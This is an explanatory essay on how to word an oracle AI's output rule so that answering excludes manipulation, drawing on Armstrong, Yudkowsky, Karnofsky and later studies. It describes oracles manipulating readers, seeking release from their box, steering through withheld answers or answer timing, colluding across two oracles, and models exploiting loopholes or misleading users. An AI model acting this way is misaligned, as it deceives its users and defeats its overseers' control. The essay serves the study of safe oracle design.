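# Wording the output rule of an oracle AI so that answering questions excludes manipulation

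## What an oracle AI is and what its output rule must say

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence system whose only permitted action is to answer questions. A person puts a question, the system returns an answer, and any further effect on the world comes about because somebody read it. LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on a forum that has hosted much of the debate, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". (The word has an unrelated sense in computability theory, where an oracle is an imaginary black box that solves a given problem instantly.)

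This definition does not concern how the system works internally. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that essentially any artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with abilities about as broad as a person's, becomes an oracle once its builders constrain how it interacts with the world. Even a computer algebra program that takes an equation and returns its solutions fits the definition, and a chatbot with no tools comes close.

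The oracle proposal grew out of a worry that a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, could steer the future toward whatever flawed goals it had. An oracle looks safer because it can influence the world only through its user. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, add that researchers could ask an oracle for help with the unsolved problems of designing safe systems that act directly in the world.

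Stuart Armstrong gave another reason in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to the 2012 paper. He argued that libertarians, communists, Kantians and religious groups would each give an autonomous AI their own values and find the others' machines unsafe, but would all describe a safe oracle as a machine that stays in its box and answers accurately. Those two requirements take far less description than a whole morality, so a safe oracle should be much easier to build than a safe autonomous AI. The LessWrong entry records the opposite view, from a taxonomy of oracles by Luke Muehlhauser. On that view, a goal-directed oracle can have a deep impact on the world even through a narrow channel of questions and answers, so it is safe only if its goals fully match human ones, and anyone able to arrange that could build the friendly autonomous system directly. Much of this disagreement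 depends on how much of human values "answers accurately" already contains, which is quite a lot, though probably not all of them.

### Boxing and the output rule

Building an AI that "only answers questions" involves two tasks. The first, called boxing, is to close every route from the machine to the world except the answer channel. Armstrong's version has a Faraday cage to block radio signals, no manipulators, and, if the developers are worried enough, a concrete bunker and explosives. The second is to specify, in an output rule, what may pass through the answer channel. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, notes that people often assume an oracle is boxed and so treat the study of oracles and the study of boxed oracles as one subject.

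Treating the box and the output rule as one problem does harm, because good work on the box can be mistaken for work on the rule. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) remark that confining the machine leaves the content of its answers unregulated. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume a perfect box for the sake of argument and find that the original problem remains, because the AI can still affect the world through its answers. The point still holds although the technology has changed. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, cite the 2012 paper for the claim that isolation offers little guarantee if the system inside is misaligned with its users. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe the older oracle work as an effort to contain an already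 finished superintelligence. They would rather train a system that never acquires a stake in what its readers do.

### One short rule, three specifications

Suppose the oracle's only output channel is a screen, and its output rule reads "light up pixels to answer the question". A person given this instruction would know what to do and wouldn't think of doing anything else, but a specification for a powerful optimiser has to settle three separate things: a physical one (which pixels the AI may light up, and that it may do nothing else), a semantic one (which patterns of pixels count as an answer) and a causal one (which effects the answer may have on the reader).

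The rule permits the machine to light up pixels but does not address the hardware's other physical effects. Armstrong illustrates the difficulty with a rule that the oracle stay in its box. Such a rule must allow waste heat to escape but forbid a laser that blasts a hole in the wall, and because both are energy leaving the box, somebody has to specify how they differ. A computer behind a screen also warms the room, draws current and gives off faint radio signals. Each of these is a possible side channel, a physical route of influence that the designers did not intend as output. Even the permitted pixels may do more than display text, since Armstrong thinks it conceivable that an oracle could hack a very advanced security lock with a blinking light.

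The semantic part of the rule must define what counts as an answer. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom reject the obvious standard, which is that a pattern counts as an answer if it states something true about the matter in question. If asked who will win an election, a machine held to strict truth could give the state of every particle in the country on the morning after the vote. The description would contain the answer, but no one could find it there. A loaded yes/no question causes a different problem. If a minister has never accepted a bribe and someone asks whether he has stopped accepting them, "yes" suggests that he used to and "no" suggests that he still does, so a system limited to those two words misleads the asker either way.

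Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom conclude in their 2012 paper that people want informative accuracy from an oracle. A good answer leaves the asker with a correct picture of what they asked about, at a level of detail they can use. Whether an answer meets that standard depends on what the asker already believes, which mistakes would matter to them, and what they were trying to find out by asking. They call the problem of meeting this standard AI-complete, an informal term for a task that nobody expects to solve without general intelligence, roughly because it takes the whole of ordinary understanding.

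If recognising an answer takes general intelligence, a filter that passes answers and blocks everything else has to be about as capable as the oracle, and then it needs a rule of its own. Otherwise, the task falls to the oracle itself, whose judgement the rule was supposed to constrain, or to human readers, who can be wrong. One danger Sarma and Hay list is that an oracle might give answers that are hard to verify and that advance an intricate plan its user knows nothing about. Such an answer could look perfectly informative to the user.

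Armstrong's argument from agreement is also weaker here. His Kantians and communists would all accept "answers accurately", but they would sometimes disagree about which true answer to a question about, say, land reform is the informative one. They would still have far less to disagree about than if they were choosing the goals of an autonomous machine.

### What an answer may do to its reader

Someone who receives an answer believes something new and usually acts on it, which is why they asked. So the causal part of the rule cannot forbid the oracle to affect its reader, since that would forbid answering. It has to distinguish the effects it allows from those it forbids. Here, a side effect is any effect of producing or delivering an answer other than informing the person who asked.

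Suppose an oracle runs on slow hardware, and a researcher asks it how to finish a protein simulation by Friday. It replies on screen that the quickest way is to connect it to the university's computing cluster. The reply satisfies the physical part of the rule, because the machine has only lit pixels, and the semantic part, because the text is true, relevant and informative. Yet if the researcher acts on it, the oracle is no longer confined to its own hardware, which is the outcome the arrangement was meant to prevent. Whether the reply was manipulation (influence that bypasses or subverts a person's judgement) depends on which of several rival definitions one adopts.

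Security specialists call the deliberate version social engineering, which means getting people to do something, such as granting access, by exploiting their trust, fears or wishes. Armstrong calls it the oracle's most dangerous tool and cites some informal experiments by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky played a boxed AI, and another person played a gatekeeper who stood to earn ten dollars by refusing to let him out. He persuaded the gatekeeper to release him in three of five games. Five games with trivial stakes show that conversation is sometimes enough, but they don't show how often it would work against a trained and supervised operator, or how much better than Yudkowsky a superhuman persuader could do.

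Many side effects occur without persuasion. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention an oracle that predicts a rise in a share price. Investors read the prediction and buy, which pushes the price up. Such a prediction is self-fulfilling, meaning that it comes true because people act on it. Mattsson and colleagues raise the same problem about any oracle whose advice changes the situation it describes.

They also show that the effect of a true answer depends on who else sees it. In one example, two players look for treasure that is equally likely to be in either of two places. If only one player picks the right place, she takes everything; otherwise they split it. Without help, each expects half. If only one player reads an oracle's answer saying where the treasure is, her expected share rises to three quarters. If both read it, each expects half again. The answer is equally accurate and lights the same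 pixels in both cases, so a rule based only on what the screen shows cannot distinguish between them.

### Rewards, and an output called *e*

An output rule written in plain words has to be turned into something that influences the oracle's behaviour. In most proposals this is a reward rule, the formula or judgement that scores the oracle's answers and so shapes which answers it prefers. The score might come from comparing a forecast with what later happened, or from a person who marks the answer.

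The second method is appealing given the trouble with informative accuracy, because people recognise a helpful answer far more easily than they define one. Armstrong allows that a system trained on human feedback might absorb the intended concept, including its spirit, without anyone having to spell it out. But he notes that the system also learns that certain responses make reward more likely, and since a person gives the reward, it has an incentive to model that person closely. Bengio and colleagues make the same complaint about current practice, in which developers train language models on human ratings and so reward outputs for their effect on the evaluator.

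An oracle can have an incentive to manipulate people without intending to do so, because a behaviour is incentivised if it raises the reward the system receives. Armstrong and O'Rourke count news aggregators as very weak manipulative oracles because the aggregators feed users stories that reinforce what they already think, though no one supposes that the aggregators intend to manipulate them.

How far ahead an oracle has an incentive to plan depends on the length of an episode, the period over which its reward is counted. Ideally, an episode covers one question. If it covers a hundred, an answer that earns little reward today may increase later reward by influencing what people ask or permit next week, and a series of individually harmless answers can add up to something harmful.

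Armstrong and O'Rourke put these pieces into a very small Markov decision process, a standard way of describing a choice by its states, actions and rewards. In the starting state, a human has just asked a question. The oracle then chooses one output from the set {*o*1, *o*2, …, *on*, *e*}. Each of the outputs *o*1 to *on* leads to an end state with some ordinary reward, higher for better answers. The output *e* leads, by an unspecified route, to the oracle's release. Release brings the maximum possible reward, *R*(*e*), which is strictly greater than the reward *R*(*oi*) for every *i* from 1 to *n*. A system that maximises reward therefore picks *e*, however good the best honest answer is.

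The result follows directly from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that a releasing output exists, that a real system could find it, and that release would yield the highest reward. They don't claim to know that any of this is true. They assume it because nobody can yet estimate how powerful such systems will be or how easily people give way, and because a design that is safe in the hardest case is also safe in easier ones. The model is therefore a way to test proposed rules and shouldn't be read as a forecast.

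Suppose instead that release is worth 1, the best honest answer is worth 0.9, and an attempt at release succeeds with probability *p*. If a failed attempt scores 0 because the reader notices a bad answer and marks it down, the attempt has a higher expected reward than the honest answer only when *p* is above 0.9, so a moderately alert reader is enough protection. But if the attempt is also a correct answer, like the advice about the computing cluster, it still scores 0.9 when it fails. Its expected reward is then *p* + 0.9(1 − *p*), which exceeds 0.9 for any *p* above zero. Checking answers for accuracy therefore deters only attempts that rely on bad answers.

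## The view that no plain-language rule is safe

Accuracy checks deter only manipulation that relies on bad answers. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that adding a sentence to the rule, such as "answer the question, and don't manipulate the reader", won't close this gap. A sentence can guide a person because the person already shares most of the speaker's purposes and fills in what the words leave out. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) gives an everyday example: a friend asked to get coffee will pour a cup or buy one, and won't come back with raw beans or a cup snatched from a stranger, although nobody mentioned beans or strangers. A program that searches for the highest-scoring output is guided only by the score, so anything the sentence leaves to good sense has no effect on the search unless the score includes it.

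### Karnofsky's program, line by line

Yudkowsky made the case in an argument with Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky thought an AI could be very powerful and still leave every decision to its user if it worked like Google Maps, which displays a route and doesn't drive the car. In May 2011 he sketched such a system in an email to the programmer Jaan Tallinn, part of a correspondence that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) agreed to publish. Slightly condensed, his program runs:

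```
U = construct_utility_function(user's request)
for each possible action a:
    outcome = prediction_function(a, data)
    keep a if U(outcome) is the highest so far
report(the action kept)
```

The program's first line turns the user's request into a utility function, which scores every outcome by how much the user would want it. The loop uses a fixed body of data to predict what would happen if somebody carried out each available action, then finds the score for that outcome. The last line displays the action with the highest score in an interface like a route map, broken into parts, with predictions for different times and assumptions. The program does not carry out the action. Karnofsky asked Tallinn which function worried him, and remarked that only the prediction function had to exceed what people and computers could already do.

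Tallinn chose the prediction function and asked what would guarantee that a system did no damage while it worked on a really hard question, such as whether a given program ever halts. Karnofsky answered that prediction is a calculation, and that people can think through an action without performing it. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) objected to nearly everything else as well. He counted four "magical" components in the program, meaning that nobody had described how they worked: grasping what the user wants, modelling the world, planning, and explaining the plan.

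Karnofsky described `construct_utility_function` as a human-quality function for understanding what the speaker wants. That one function call therefore has to solve the whole problem of making answers accurate and informative. A small mistake there can do more harm than a vague answer would, because the loop keeps whichever action scores best, and an action can score best because the resulting formula overrates it.

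Yudkowsky also doubted the loop. No route planner tries every route, so a general problem solver would need shortcuts too, and its suggestion would depend on what those shortcuts make easy to find as well as on what the user wants. He used the Rubik's Cube as an example. Anyone can check what a given sequence of moves does, yet researchers needed fifteen years to prove that some position takes at least twenty moves, and fifteen more to find an algorithm that solves any position in twenty. A planner that improved on such results would have to do original research and write its own code. This is mostly an argument about how complicated the machine would be. It bears on the output rule only indirectly, in that a designer who knows what the first line specifies still can't tell what the last line will display.

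The objection to `report` matters more here. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion, could recommend a pawn move, but its reason for the move was a search tree of billions of continuations. A far more capable system might name a DNA sequence whose protein cures cancer, and no human could confirm that the protein folds as claimed. Yudkowsky predicted that after having to take a dozen such answers on faith, the developers would add a requirement to the utility function that plans be understandable. The program would then be maximising a function that depends partly on the user's state of mind.

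The loop in Karnofsky's original version scores actions by what would follow if somebody did them. No line scores the report by its effect on the reader, so Yudkowsky's objection applies to the program that developers would be tempted to turn this one into. Karnofsky defended the original in the comments under Yudkowsky's reply. He proposed that the system compute its plan and then display it with a fixed printing algorithm that no utility function drives, so that people could examine the plan and adjust the program before anyone acted on the plan.

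Yudkowsky thought this would be hard, though he didn't call it impossible, because explaining a superhuman plan seems to require reasoning about which statements a person will understand or misunderstand. He added that people who ask about a plan's effects mean the effects they care about. Suppose a plan frees up a lot of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music. A printing algorithm with no information about the value of music may leave that out, and one that lists every altered file produces a description too long for anyone to finish reading.

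Karnofsky replied that ordinary software had solved this sort of problem many times. Yudkowsky pointed to the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a film-recommendation contest. That entry blended 107 algorithms and was much harder to interpret than a route map. Neither had evidence about the kind of system they were discussing. Fourteen years later, language models do explain themselves in fluent prose, but partly because developers trained them on people's ratings of that prose. This training is closer to Yudkowsky's amended program than to Karnofsky's fixed printer.

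### "Just more English"

Telling an oracle AI to make suggestions and not do anything is, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "just more English". People test such an instruction by imagining an action and asking whether it sounds like showing someone a plan or like going and doing things. The test works because the person applying it supplies the distinction. A programmer has to build that distinction from what Yudkowsky describes as a webcam that feeds data in, a monitor that puts data out, and a criterion defined over some combination of the monitor, the people looking at it and the rest of the world. In those terms, "explain the plan" becomes something like modeling the user, predicting how closely the user's beliefs will match reality after each possible explanation, and choosing the explanation on that basis. Yudkowsky finds this version much scarier than the English one, understandably, since it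 tells a machine to select messages for their effect on a mind.

Yudkowsky also issued a standing challenge: given any specification, he will ask for the vague parts to be stated in mathematics, then show a neutral judge how the mathematics would go wrong. His one example of a sufficiently precise design is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. Yudkowsky says Hutter came to accept that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of its reward button. One success doesn't show that the challenge would always succeed, and a critic who can reject any proposal as too vague can't easily lose. But Yudkowsky is right to ask for the mathematics first, because nobody can judge whether an English rule is safe until someone says how it will be turned into a score.

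### A patient's question

An invented example shows why that translation matters. A patient partway through a course of tablets asks an oracle, "Will I be well in a year?" If it answers "Yes, probably", she continues the treatment, and the answer proves right 60% of the time. If it answers "No", she stops the treatment and almost always stays ill, so the answer proves right 95% of the time. If it answers "Yes, certainly", she is so reassured that she skips her check-ups, and she recovers only half the time. She also rates each answer out of ten.

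| Answer | What the patient does | Proves right | Average squared gap between belief and outcome | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, probably" | Continues treatment | 60% | 0.24 | 6/10 |
| "No" | Stops treatment | 95% | 0.05 | 2/10 |
| "Yes, certainly" | Skips check-ups | 50% | 0.50 | 9/10 |

If the rule is "be correct", then "No" wins easily.

The rule "Make the reader's belief match the outcome" also favours "No", though it sounds like an improvement because it concerns what the patient ends up understanding. If she believes each answer literally, she puts her chance of being well at 60%, zero or 100%. The score is the average squared difference between her belief and what happens, counting being well as 1 and being ill as 0, so lower is better. "No" is off by 1 in the 5% of cases where she recovers anyway, which averages 0.05. "Yes, probably" averages 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or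 0.24.

Under the rule "satisfy the reader", the top answer is "Yes, certainly", with nine out of ten. The oracle has its medical facts right and none of the three rules mentions persuasion, yet all three rank another answer above the one a good doctor would give.

The second rule would still reward harmful answers if it were amended to compare the patient's belief with her actual chance of recovery, given the answer she received. "Yes, probably" would get a perfect score, since she believes her chance is 60% and it is 60%. "You have a 5% chance" would also get a perfect score if she believed it and stopped the treatment, lowering her chance to 5%.

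The example resembles one that a commenter, Viliam_Bur, posted in the discussion of Karnofsky's proposal. Yudkowsky retells it in simpler form. A man asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The system replies that he won't get rid of it, that he will soon die unavoidably, and that the report is 99.999% reliable. He kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. The story is slightly muddled, because "you won't" was false if death counts as getting rid of the disease. But the prediction of an early death comes true, and only because he read it.

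Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that each choice of target fails differently. If the target is accurate predictions, self-fulfilling ones are acceptable. If it is how good the final result is, the system may say false things that lead people to whatever it counts as good. If it is the user's happiness, the system has reason to talk the user into taking drugs.

In each of these cases, the quantity being maximised includes the user's reaction. A designer who sets such a target has told the system to optimise the user, a problem known as user maximisation. Suppose a system chooses the policy that makes it most probable that the user's instructions get carried out. If the designer fixes the instructions before the search starts, the system can raise that probability only by doing the work. But if the instructions are a variable in the formula, the system can also raise it by getting the user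 to ask for something easier. Yudkowsky argues more generally in *User manipulation* that a powerful system has an incentive by default to influence its users or programmers whenever its goal involves steps that pass through them. The patient's health a year from now and her approval both depend on which answer she reads, so a system that maximises either one chooses its answer by how it will affect her.

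### Banning the bad answer

Suppose the developers notice the flat "No" and add a ban on discouraging patients. The ban seems to work if the oracle can choose only between the two remaining answers, because "Yes, probably" is then the best under "be correct". But an oracle that composes its own sentences can search more widely, and it might find "You'll still be coming to see us in a year, and the nausea clears up within days of your last tablet." This sounds cheerful and both halves are true, but it leaves out that most patients who keep taking the tablets recover. The patient stops taking them, stays ill and keeps her appointments, so the answer proves right, say, 94% of the time, one percentage point below the best the search could do without the ban.

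The cheerful sentence is a nearest unblocked strategy, the closest permitted substitute for a forbidden behaviour. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives a longer example. Programmers give an AI the goal of human happiness, and at first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, so the programmers subtract 100 points for that. It then plans to use cocaine, and after they penalise the known drugs, to invent a new one. Further bans lead it to consider building a separate machine to administer heroin, then paying people to do it, then running an advertising campaign to persuade people to take it voluntarily. Eventually a patch makes it return to helping with the garbage, and everything looks fine until its options widen again. By then it is too capable for anyone to edit against its will.

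Arbital says this happens only under three conditions. First, something must be searching for ways to reach a goal, so that when one way is blocked the search moves on to a similar one. Second, there must be too many options for anyone to list. In noughts and crosses a designer can forbid the centre square and check that no other square does the same job, but nobody can check every sentence a patient might read. Third, the ban must be narrower than its purpose. The developers wanted to stop the oracle from talking patients out of treatment that helps them, but they banned only discouraging language.

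Arbital notes that people do much the same when a new law closes off a profitable scheme. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko did too when it designed fleets for a naval wargame tournament. It found that warships could serve as the fuel tenders a fleet had to keep in the rear, and could then trade places with damaged ships at the front. The tournament's directors changed the rules for 1982. By Lenat's account, the change opened more loopholes than it closed, including one that let a damaged ship fire on itself and sink so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility.

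Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, commented on the Arbital entry that he agreed with most of it but drew a different lesson. He thinks a system that maximises some target minus a few ad hoc penalties is so obviously doomed that he doesn't expect reasonable people to build one. He also thinks sophisticated systems may not pursue explicitly represented goals. Yudkowsky replied that advanced systems will probably choose whichever of a rich set of options maximises something, and that the approval-based designs Christiano preferred would turn out to do this too once somebody spelled out how they work.

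The two disagree mainly about whether the oracle will search through possible replies for the one with the best consequences. A present-day language model doesn't obviously do this when it answers. Its training comes closer, since it strengthens whatever kinds of reply earned reward, so the model can learn to exploit a loophole in the rule without looking for one when it answers.

Another reply is that people don't need a separate ban for every case. Stuart Armstrong imagines a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owner forbids it to break white vases, then it breaks a blue one, and the owner has to keep adding colours to the ban. A child would understand the general restriction much sooner, and Armstrong asks whether a system could learn it from a few such bans. Even the first ban requires some generalisation, because the robot has to recognise white vases in any light and any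 room.

This might work well for vases, where the intended rule is simpler than a list of colours. It looks less promising where an unintended rule fits the same examples. Developers who had banned both the flat "No" and the sentence about nausea would hope the system had learned not to talk patients out of useful treatment. But the rule "say nothing a reviewer will object to" fits both bans equally well, and Armstrong himself worries that a system taught this way might learn to manipulate people. Arbital presents an even more pessimistic view of learning from examples. Although "poisonous" is a single word, the set of poisonous molecules has no simple boundary, and a list of labelled samples is unlikely to show where that boundary lies.

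### Understanding a rule and being moved by it

Language models weaken that last argument, since they don't have to work out what "discouraging" means from a handful of cases. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argues that Yudkowsky and his colleagues used to treat it as hard both to specify a function that ranks outcomes roughly as an ordinary person would and to get an AI to care about that function. He thinks GPT-4 shows that the first task is easier than they claimed. He says it generally does what he intends rather than what he literally wrote, and can tell good outcomes from bad nearly as reliably as an average person, so developers could soon query such a model instead of writing the function by hand. Barnett explicitly doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. If he is right, the first line of Karnofsky's program is much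 more feasible than it was in 2012.

In a 2024 comment on his 2007 essay about a wish-granting device, Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligence to know what people want. In the essay, the device is asked to get a relative away from a burning building and can satisfy the wording in ways that harm her. He wrote that the essay was about how much information has to enter a system's preferences, which he put at more than a hundred bits and less than a billion. A system uses its beliefs to predict what the patient would like to happen, but its preferences determine which answer it gives her. A model that predicts her wishes perfectly might use the prediction to help her or to find the sentence that makes her stop taking her tablets.

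Others in the thread thought this missed the point, because instruction-trained models do what people mean rather than just describe it. One of them conceded that a model may give an answer that sounds good instead of what it believes, or write a rhyming poem when asked for one that doesn't rhyme. It is hard to say how common such lapses are, and Schneier and Raghavan complain that no major benchmark measures whether an AI does what its user means.

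One experiment tests understanding and behaviour separately. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many objects, such as gold rings, as possible but also to comply with the user, who then asked for "some". When the researchers asked what the user wanted, every large model chose "more than one" every time. Yet Llama-3.1-70B handed over exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, even when it had as many as 10,000. Gemini 2.0 Flash exploited the same loophole, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Qwen models usually gave more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the largest Qwen model were more inclined to exploit loopholes when the test used an ambiguously worded tax law or card-game rule and they could switch to whichever reading gave the better outcome. These models are several generations old, and the researchers gave them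 the conflicting goal. The experiment shows that a model can understand a request and still not do what the user meant when it has a conflicting goal. It doesn't show where an ordinary oracle would get such a goal.

Training a model to satisfy users can make it more likely to mislead them. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied small Llama models fine-tuned to satisfy users in a simulated shop, where the assistant had product information that the customer lacked. Before this training, one model claimed that a product had the feature the customer wanted in 20.9% of cases where it had no information about the feature, and in 11.8% of cases where its information was unfavourable. Afterwards, the figures were 84.5% and 67.9%. The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from its answers to multiple-choice questions, and concluded that it had mainly become uncommitted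 to reporting the truth, rather than confused about what was true.

This result shows, in a small but real system, how an answer like "Yes, certainly" scores best under the rule "satisfy the reader". It is weaker evidence against plain-language rules in general, because the training rewarded satisfaction and did not penalize misleading the customer. Adding such a penalty would have made the test fairer, though someone would first have had to decide which true sentences count as misleading.

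## Listing the permitted outputs and ruling out side effects

A designer who doesn't want to decide which true sentences mislead people can stop the oracle from composing sentences. The output rule then lists the outputs the machine may produce and forbids everything else, without referring to readers. This removes one of the conditions under which Arbital expects a nearest unblocked strategy, because a designer can check five permitted answers as thoroughly as the nine squares of a noughts-and-crosses board. However, somebody has to think of every useful answer in advance, and "everything else" needs about as much definition as "answer" did.

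### "Yes", "no" and "undetermined"

The strictest version is throttling, which limits the oracle to "yes", "no" and "undetermined". *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* lists a similar yes/no limit among the proposed controls for superintelligent oracles. A throttled oracle can't plead with its operator or play on anyone's fears. It also can't explain to a researcher how to finish a protein simulation on time, though it can answer whether the researcher's own plan would work.

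One three-way answer carries about 1.6 bits of information, where a bit is a single yes/no choice. Twenty such answers can form 3²⁰, or 3,486,784,401, different sequences, which is about 32 bits. A person who spent ten seconds considering where each sequence might lead would need about 1,100 years to review them all. A designer can therefore vet the three permitted words in a moment and still know very little about the effect of a month's consultations.

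An honest oracle can't choose freely among those sequences, since the facts settle most of its answers. But it can still use "undetermined" to steer, even if every "yes" and "no" is true. Suppose a health ministry asks whether each of twenty drugs would pass a trial, and the oracle can tell that all twenty would. By answering "yes" to some and "undetermined" to the rest, it picks the ministry's research programme from 2²⁰ possibilities, a little over a million, and every "yes" will prove right. Trials would eventually expose a false "yes" but not a false "undetermined", because nobody would test those drugs.

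The reward rule can discourage withholding. Suppose a correct "yes" or "no" earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and "undetermined" scores 0. Answering then has the higher expected reward whenever the oracle is more than 75% confident, and an oracle that withholds an answer it is sure of gives up a point. To apply this scoring, the ministry would have to test some drugs at random, whatever the oracle said about them. Even then, losing a point deters steering only if steering can't earn the oracle more than a point later, which depends on how far ahead its reward extends.

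According to an argument from online discussions of oracles, even a yes/no oracle would be dangerous in the worst case, where its reward extends indefinitely. Such an oracle would maximise some function over the long run. It answers the first *n* questions correctly, and people come to trust it. By then it has worked out a procedure that would maximise its function if people carried it out. Any finite procedure can be written as a string of zeros and ones, which the oracle can convey one digit at a time through yes/no answers. So, on this argument, the oracle can eventually get people to carry out the procedure.

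The claim about strings is correct, but it proves less than it seems to. A series of answers spells out a program only for someone who asks "Is the first digit 1?", then "Is the second digit 1?", and so on, and who then runs the result. For a program of one kilobyte, that takes 8,192 questions. People who don't want a program from an untrusted machine can decline to ask for one, and if they fix all their questions in advance, no answer can influence the next question. (Someone who does want a dangerous program can extract it this way from a perfectly obedient oracle, so throttling is a poor defence against malicious users.)

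A weaker claim, which doesn't depend on the strings, is that an oracle with a long-term goal and a good track record could slant its answers to important questions that nobody can check. Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* presents this problem as a dialogue. An optimist proposes asking an oracle which of two policies would better get the world through the dangers of advanced AI. The answer is a single bit, but a great deal depends on it. A sceptic replies that if the designers got the oracle's goals wrong, it might pick the policy that helps a hostile AI later on. Limiting the length of the output prevents persuasive prose, but an oracle can mislead people who already trust it without such prose.

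The sceptic also objects that the machine could send information through the timing of its answers. If it can choose any of a thousand distinguishable milliseconds in which to print "yes", the delay can carry about ten bits, six times as much as the word. The optimist would control the timing, for instance by releasing every answer at a fixed moment, which easily closes the channel once someone has noticed it.

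### Choosing from a fixed list

Armstrong and O'Rourke generalise throttling to a low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose its answer from a list that people fix in advance, such as the companies on a stock exchange or a set of research proposals. If no output on the list leads to the oracle's release, the oracle can't choose one that does, however much reward release would bring. For more open questions, they suggest estimating the length of the shortest message that could do harm and permitting only shorter ones.

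The estimate of *K* is a weak point because the effect of a short message depends on what its reader already knows. A four-letter word that means nothing to a stranger may be an instruction to someone who agreed on its meaning beforehand. A hand-picked list is safer because a person can consider what would happen if the oracle chose each entry.

The list settles part of the question and the reward rule settles the rest. For a list of companies whose shares will rise or fall over the next week, Armstrong and O'Rourke offer this reward:

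*R*(*o*) = (|*L*| − *r*(*o*)) / (|*L*| − 1)

Here |*L*| is the number of companies and *r*(*o*) is the rank of the chosen company *o*, so the reward is 1 for choosing the best performer and 0 for choosing the worst. People read the answer, act on it, wait for the week to end and then give the reward, which ends the episode.

The reward can also depend on a judgement that nobody has written down. Suppose a foundation asks which project on its list is most likely to succeed. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that it fund both the oracle's choice and a project picked at random for comparison, then reward the oracle for how much better its choice does, by a standard that may be entirely subjective. This is less risky than having people rate free text, because an oracle that has learned to flatter can do so only by naming a project, though it might still name the one that will impress the foundation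 most.

Armstrong and O'Rourke call it crucial that the reward covers only the next answer, since harmless answers can add up to a harmful result over a longer episode. Using two oracles at once creates the same problem. Suppose the designers are confident that any five-bit message is safe, which gives them 32 messages to vet, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. If they ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five, the two halves can combine into 32 × 32 = 1,024 messages that nobody has vetted. In their notation, *L* may contain only safe answers while *L* × *L*, the set of all pairs, contains dangerous ones.

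When two oracles each supply half of an answer, people can prevent collusion by checking the first half before they ask for the second. They reward the first oracle, shut it down and then start the next. This doesn't work for an answer such as a padlock's combination, because nobody can test half of it alone. Both oracles' rewards then depend on the complete message, and each could contribute its half of a message that gets them both released.

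### Questions whose best answer stays the same

A short list doesn't prevent self-fulfilling predictions, so Armstrong and O'Rourke restrict the questions as well. They add a blank answer, ∅, to the list, which stands for the oracle producing no output. A reward is "top answer preserving" if:

argmax over *o*′ in *L* of E(*R*(*o*′) | *o* = ∅) = argmax over *o*′ in *L* of E(*R*(*o*′))

In this formula, *o* is the oracle's actual output, *R*(*o*′) is the reward for a candidate answer *o*′, E is the expected value, and argmax picks the candidate with the highest expected reward. The left side gives the answer that would score best if the oracle stayed silent, and the right side gives the one that scores best when people read it. If the two sides match, publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best.

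Suppose an oracle must name one of three companies. If it stays silent, A's shares will gain 5%, B's 4% and C's 1%. Naming a company makes investors buy its shares, which raises the gain. The table shows the reward under the ranking formula, without counting the blank answer.

| Points added to the named company's gain | Reward for naming A | Reward for naming B | Reward for naming C |
|---|---|---|---|
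| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If naming a company has a small effect, A is the only best answer, as it would have been had the oracle stayed silent, and the question passes. If the effect is two points, naming B lifts it above A, so the oracle gets the full reward for either answer. If the effect is ten points, any company wins once the oracle names it. The reward then gives the oracle no reason to choose A, and its choice may depend on something the designers never considered. Armstrong and O'Rourke regard this last kind of question as the worst to ask, because the oracle is determining the outcome more than describing it.

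The patient's question, "Will I be well in a year?", also fails the test. "Yes" is the better answer if she hears nothing and continues her treatment, but "no" is better if she reads the reply, because reading "no" makes her stop treatment.

To apply the test, the designers have to predict how people would react to every answer on the list, including those the oracle never gives. This is easy for tomorrow's weather, because the weather doesn't depend on the forecast. A share price forecast will clearly affect the price, but it is hard to say by how much. An epidemic forecast may be harder still, since people stay at home if it is frightening and go out if it is reassuring. The designers would need a good model of the public before they could tell whether the question was safe to ask.

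### Proofs that only a checker reads

A theorem follows from given axioms whether or not anyone reads the proof, and the oracle at the end of Yudkowsky's dialogue relies on this. People choose a theorem and write it in the formal language of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a short list of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics. The oracle searches for a proof and passes it to a proof checker, a program that tests whether each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a permitted step. The checker prints 1 if the proof passes and 0 if it doesn't. Thermite then destroys the checker, and nobody sees the proof.

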